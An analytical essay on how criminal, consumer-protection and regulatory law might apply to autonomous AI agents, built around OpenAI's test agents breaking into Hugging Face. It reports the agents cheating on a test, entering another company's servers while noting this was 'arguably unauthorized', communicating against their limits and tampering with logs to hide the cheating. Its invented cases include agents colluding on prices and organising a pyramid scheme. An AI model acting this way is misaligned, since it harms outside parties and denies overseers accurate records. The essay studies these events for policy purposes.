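If a court applied the Perplexity ruling to the Hugging Face break-in, it would have to find either that OpenAI accessed the servers or that nobody did. The statute covers companies as well as people. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents, with no customer's computer in between, so the ruling may make access easier to prove against OpenAI than against Perplexity.

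Perplexity argued that any intent to enter Amazon's protected pages belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. OpenAI could not name such a user, but that does not prove that its own staff intended the intrusion. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so a prosecutor there would have to address it, though a judge could reasonably say that it was about a different problem.

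### The FBI and the Justice Department

Prosecutors have shown little interest in testing these arguments. FBI Director Kash Patel called AI hacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September 2026, in reply to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had opened an investigation. Patel said the bureau needed to pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Associated Press. He also said it should not punish the maker of a lawful product that a criminal later altered.

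Neither description fits the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the models for lawful research and no criminal altered them. Patel was talking about where to spend the FBI's resources, so his answer does not settle how the bureau reads the law. Attorney General Todd Blanche seemed more open to a criminal investigation. He said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

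The FBI had not announced an investigation of the intrusions by late September, and no federal charges were publicly known by early December. Hugging Face's attitude toward OpenAI may be one reason. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent", and the two companies worked together to investigate. Prosecutors do not need a victim's consent to bring a case, but a case is less attractive to them when the victim is on friendly terms with the accused.

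Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks a person who did the same thing would have been treated much more harshly. He told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggests that the Justice Department might have been more willing to prosecute if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

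### California sues without alleging a crime

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law requires him to prove that OpenAI meant its agents to attack anyone. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

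Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading promise separately, but its orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

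OpenAI's spokesman replied that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a risky defence, because it is hard to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if every lab had identified it.

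In a separate civil suit filed in September, the plaintiffs ask a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. They argue that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Is there a gap in the criminal law?

Legal scholars were debating crimes without a guilty human mind well before 2026. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that criminal law falls short when an AI system causes harm and no identifiable person behind it has committed a crime. They thought convicting the AI itself was not absurd in theory, since the law already convicts corporations, but they rejected the idea because of its drawbacks and because it would change the law too radically. They preferred modest changes to the laws that apply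 to people and wider civil liability.

The Hugging Face case supports scepticism about punishing software. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model soon after the intrusion. A court could have done little more to the model, and convicting it would not have helped Hugging Face.

#### Recklessness

One reply is that prosecutors can look for recklessness instead of intent. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, gave the Associated Press the example of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner does not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could.

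OpenAI had some warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though they were supposed to do neither. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests, and the break-in followed within days. Axios drew attention to this sequence in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

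OpenAI can answer that it closed the weaknesses it knew about, and that the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand what the other team had seen. The second point is a good defence for those leaders, because nobody can consciously disregard a risk they do not know about. It would be weaker for anyone who knew about the events of May and approved the new tests.

Even proof of recklessness would not be enough under the CFAA, which punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they intentionally gained access. Some other crimes do not require intent, so the intrusion itself is harder to prosecute than some of the harm it causes. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, for example, prosecutors might be able to charge manslaughter, which in many states requires only recklessness or serious negligence.

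#### The company's state of mind

The other common answer is to hold the company liable. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, so prosecutors would still have to find a guilty employee. Some courts have combined what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A court could do the same with the team that saw the activity in May and the staff who restarted the tests in July. But that would only establish what the company knew, and the CFAA requires intentional access.

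In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed a larger change. He would treat an algorithm like an employee if a company controls it and benefits from it. Courts could then hold the company responsible for what the algorithm does, much as Ohm's substitution implies.

Under this approach, the agents' written reasoning would become important evidence. During the attack, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and continued. A jury might well convict an employee who wrote that in an email and then went ahead. But researchers and courts have no agreed way to tell whether such text from an agent reflects anything like a human intention.

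In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told that the systems around them were simulated. A human employee who believed that would have a good defence. If courts treated a model's reasoning as the company's state of mind, a company could protect itself by telling every agent that nothing it touches is real. To prevent that, courts would have to examine why the company gave the false instruction, and therefore how its staff had acted.

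Diamantis's requirement that the company benefit is also hard to apply here. OpenAI says the agents' cheating did not improve their scores, and answers stolen from Hugging Face would only have made the test less useful. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI benefited from running the test, if not from the break-in.

Australian law already defines corporate fault more broadly. Under the federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. California's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety would be relevant evidence. But the Code attributes acts to a company when an employee, agent or officer commits them, and "agent" almost certainly means a person. A prosecutor might therefore prove the company's intention but have trouble proving that it committed the act.

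#### A new offence?

The CFAA has a fairly narrow gap, which Congress could fill without deciding whether software has a mind, by making it a crime to recklessly run an agent that enters someone else's computer. Prosecutors would then ask what the company's staff knew about the agent and what they did to contain it. Congress had made no such change by early December 2026.

The main argument against this offence is that companies need to test dangerous abilities before they release a model, and researchers who fear prison may test less. They may also stop looking for past failures. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by going back to check. Requiring recklessness would protect careful testers, but it would also give careless companies another reason to keep quiet. California already accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its other incidents, and a criminal investigation would probably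 make the company's lawyers even more cautious.

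## Who claims authority over autonomous agents

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on harm by autonomous agents, but several authorities could already claim jurisdiction over it. Prosecutors would treat an agent's break-in as hacking, while consumer-protection agencies ask what the agent's maker promised and how careful the maker was. Some members of Congress want a safety regulator in the Commerce Department. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report certain incidents.

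| Text | Enforcer | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Justice Department and state attorneys general | Hacking by an agent, plus fault by its operator or developer | Announced on 1 October; no known vote |
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | An unfair or deceptive business practice | In force; investigation under way |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | State attorney general | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, or harm to a public right | In force; suit against OpenAI pending |
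| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Development of the most advanced models | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Planned release of an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Development of advanced models, or unintended harm to a third party | Discussion draft |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and state attorney general | A "critical safety incident" | In force since January 2026 |
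| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the state attorney general | A "critical safety incident" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | A "serious incident" | In force for the riskiest general-purpose models; postponed for most high-risk systems |

### Extending the hacking law

In a 1 October news release carried by Targeted News Service, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act.

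The bill has separate standards for the people who run agents and the companies that build them. Yeh (葉, 2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, summarises them as follows:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

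Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan differently, as liability for "reckless design" by companies and "reckless deployment" by users. The difference matters most for developers, because a company that never thought about a risk may be negligent but is not usually reckless. American law seldom imprisons people for mere negligence, so the version in Yeh's summary would probably meet more resistance.

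OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It was measuring the agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could. A case under the developer standard would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator standard would be harder to meet, because a prosecutor would need evidence of what the staff who started the test knew. The bill's drafters would also have to address the CFAA's existing ban on lawsuits over negligently designed software, which seems to conflict with the developer standard.

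Only federal prosecutors can now bring charges under the CFAA. According to Yeh, the bill would also let state attorneys general pursue operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. If this means criminal charges, it would be unusual, because Congress normally lets states enforce federal law only through civil suits, as it did with robocalls. Even if states could only sue, enforcement would depend less on the Justice Department, which has brought no known charges over the 2026 intrusions.

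Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not use the current CFAA for these hacks, also doubts that amending it would help. He told CyberScoop that such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". Congress could address that objection by dropping the reference to AI and punishing anyone who recklessly runs software that breaks into a computer. This would cover both worms and agents.

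It is unclear whether the senators had introduced the bill by 1 October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that day that they had, but a day later *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley made his case the day before the announcement, at a hearing on "rogue AI" held by a subcommittee he chairs. He treated agents as products, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

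Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Such interference is a problem for any enforcer who acts afterwards, because the logs may be the best evidence.

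Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, thought companies could already face civil claims under state negligence and product liability law, and under federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices. He thought criminal statutes that require proof of human intent would be harder to apply. He proposed holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have helped Hugging Face, which lost only data and staff time.

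Ohm also suggested that Congress let people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, LaCasse reported. Victims can already sue an intruder under the Act. His proposal would let them sue the agent's developer or deployer even if that company intended no intrusion.

Other witnesses wanted to know about dangers earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, called for giving independent researchers employee-level access throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to share their incident logs with outsiders. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

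Existing law already covers some attacks that use AI, as a case from Mexico showed. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attacker who used an AI system to target a water utility in Monterrey. The system tried thousands of passwords but failed because the utility had changed its default ones. The attacker was human and had an obvious purpose, so prosecutors would have no trouble proving intent if they could find him.

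Senators disagreed about regulation mainly because of China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let agents "go crazy" when it restricts the internet so severely. President Trump had taken a lighter approach the day before the hearing, when AI executives signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

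### Consumer protection without a guilty mind

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

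The FTC can use its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices without proving that anyone intended a break-in. If a company promised customers that its agents could not leave a test environment, but they could, the agency might call the promise deceptive. The unfairness test would be harder to satisfy for an intrusion, because the agency must show substantial injury to consumers. A hacked company's customers may have lost privacy, but they may never have dealt with the AI company.

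The FTC's position on toolmakers is also unsettled, since it has set aside its order against Rytr over fake reviews. But the objection to holding toolmakers responsible for their users' misuse is weaker if an agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to.

California has moved from investigating OpenAI to suing it. A state statute also stops defendants from arguing that AI caused a harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). A company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute does not make it automatically liable. Liu reported that a separate September civil suit by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on the state's computer-access law.

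Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People harmed by an agent's actions are often third parties, because they neither bought the product nor agreed to its terms.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals would create a federal regulator that could act before any harm occurs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would put it in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how closely the regulator would supervise companies:

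- Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

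The timing of supervision matters as much as its strictness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the agents' message board, but only if they could access the right logs and understand them.

The Commerce Department could plausibly oversee autonomous agents because it has a small institute that tests AI models, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. But Congress has not chosen it. A bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead have the Energy Department test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsors were pressing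 congressional leaders for a vote in September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for "catastrophic" risks in October.

Two further bills deal with agents more directly. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, describes a bipartisan House bill that would set security standards for companies to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in, and cited the incident when he promoted the bill. He wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a fiduciary duty for agents to act in their users' interests (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). That duty would protect users, but Hugging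 Face had no relationship with whoever ran the agents.

### What companies must report

An enforcer cannot investigate an incident that nobody reports. According to Yeh, Ohm told the senators that companies have no legal duty to report when attackers hack or misuse their most advanced models. That is largely true under federal law, but at least some states do require companies to report such incidents.

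California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a capable agent built on a smaller model may fall outside it.

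The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to undermine its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce such behaviour is excluded. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating might still qualify, because OpenAI was testing their hacking and not their honesty. The company could reply that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

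Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Under Article 55, companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, requires a first report within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

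Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has informed the authority. These duties will have little effect before December 2027, when most of the rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

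A "serious incident" under the AI Act means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An agent that secretly copies a company's price list might cause none of these. The case for reporting is stronger if it copies customers' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

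### Existing law or a new body?

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through legal liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has objected to exempting AI companies from liability. His objection supports the best argument for existing law, which is that a company should be liable for the damage it causes, whether it used software, machinery or staff. An exemption would leave victims to pay for risks the company chose to take.

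Courts have also tested existing law's rules for decades. Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", and a judge who can decide whether a factory took reasonable care can ask much the same question about a test environment. Existing law can also be used sooner. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in, while most measures in the SAFE AI draft would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

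But a suit that is filed quickly may still take a long time to win, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Ohm himself expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clearer statute. Liability also deters a company only to the extent that the company expects victims to discover the harm, trace it and afford a lawyer.

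The best argument for a new regulator is that it could prevent harm. An agency with access to a company's tests could order better isolation before an AI agent reached anyone else's computer, without having to show that there was a victim or criminal intent. It could also compare incidents at several companies and notice a pattern in faults that each company had treated as isolated.

Prevention has drawbacks that lawsuits avoid. A regulator that must approve every advanced model could delay useful ones, come to depend on the companies for expertise, and miss dangers its staff had not thought of. These are reasons to limit the regulator's powers, but not to rely on lawsuits for harms too large for any company to compensate. Civil liability may be enough for an ordinary intrusion with a known victim and a solvent company.

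### Three invented cases

The following comparison analyzes how the routes might work, since courts have barely tested them on agents. It treats the federal proposals as if Congress had passed them.

In the first case, a wholesaler rents an agent from a developer and asks it to find missing invoices. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's server and copies its files. Nobody at the wholesaler or the developer wanted this.

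In the second, two online shops let agents set the price of the same lamp, which costs each shop $6. A thousand people buy the lamp each day. If both shops charge $9, they share the customers and each earns $1,500 a day. If one cuts its price to $8.90, it gets all the customers and earns $2,900 that day. But if the other responds the next day and both prices fall to $7, each shop earns only $500 a day, and the first shop loses its extra $1,400 within two days. Agents that learn this may keep the price at $9 without exchanging a message.

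The third case comes from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent organises an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people through an online job platform to set up a company, arrange its finances and run meetings. In this version, none of them knows what the others are doing.

| Route | Unintended intrusion | Price-fixing agents | Crime split among hired people |
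|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking law with the Hawley–Murphy changes | Prosecutors or state attorneys general; a reckless operator, or a developer without reasonable safeguards | Nobody, because there is no intrusion | Nobody, unless the agent also hacks |
| Consumer protection | FTC or a state; a misleading promise or substantial consumer injury | FTC, under its separate competition power; probably more than matching prices | FTC or a state; a deceptive scheme and a defendant responsible for it |
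| Commerce Department regulator | Regulator; a dangerous model or a broken rule | Regulator, only if its tests covered collusion | Regulator; a model prone to organising crimes |
| Incident reports | Probably none without injury or wider disruption | None | Probably none without injury |

The intrusion has the most possible enforcers. Under the SAFE AI draft, the supplier could also argue that the developer must pay because its model harmed a third party, even if nobody was careless. But the supplier may never find out, because its records would show a valid login and an investigator might suspect an employee. The wholesaler might see only a completed list of invoices.

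Price-fixing fits none of the new proposals well. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which usually enforces the law against it, must prove an agreement between competitors, and two agents that learn to match each other's prices may never make one. The FTC can also act against unfair methods of competition. But in a 1984 case about parallel pricing, a federal appeals court required evidence of collusion or oppressive conduct, such as anticompetitive intent, which would again raise the question of state of mind. The Energy Department bill lists "a significant erosion" of economic competition among its adverse incidents, but matching prices at two lamp shops would hardly qualify, and customers who saw a price of $9 would have no reason to complain.

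Consumer-protection law works better for the pyramid scheme. The FTC treats such schemes as deceptive and need not prove that anyone meant to cheat the recruits. It could sue the company and perhaps freeze its money. A criminal case would be much harder, because the user wanted only to make money legally and the hired people thought they were doing ordinary jobs.

Under English criminal law's long-standing doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as though he had committed it himself. Krook gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was not. The doctrine traces responsibility back to a person with a guilty mind, but in the pyramid scheme it leads back to software.

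Krook applies UK law to five situations, each with a user, an agent, a developer and hired workers. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of those nine outcomes concern the agent itself, which cannot be guilty in any of the situations. Krook may overstate liability elsewhere. He says that a user who starts one crime can be liable for a larger one that the user foresaw as possible, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intent.

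Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers when their agents create systemic risks. He compares a user who loses control of an agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal. This seems fair for a developer or a business that chose to run the agent, but harsh for the workers. Krook describes an advertisement on RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people, that sought someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. A person who takes such a job cannot reasonably be expected to investigate whether it is part of a crime.

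Each worker hired in the pyramid scheme would see one lawful errand, and a job platform might see several unrelated ones. If the agent used several platforms, only its own log would connect the errands. None of the four routes would necessarily require the user to keep that log. A duty to preserve these logs for a fixed period would help investigators in all three cases, including the intrusion that looked like an ordinary login.
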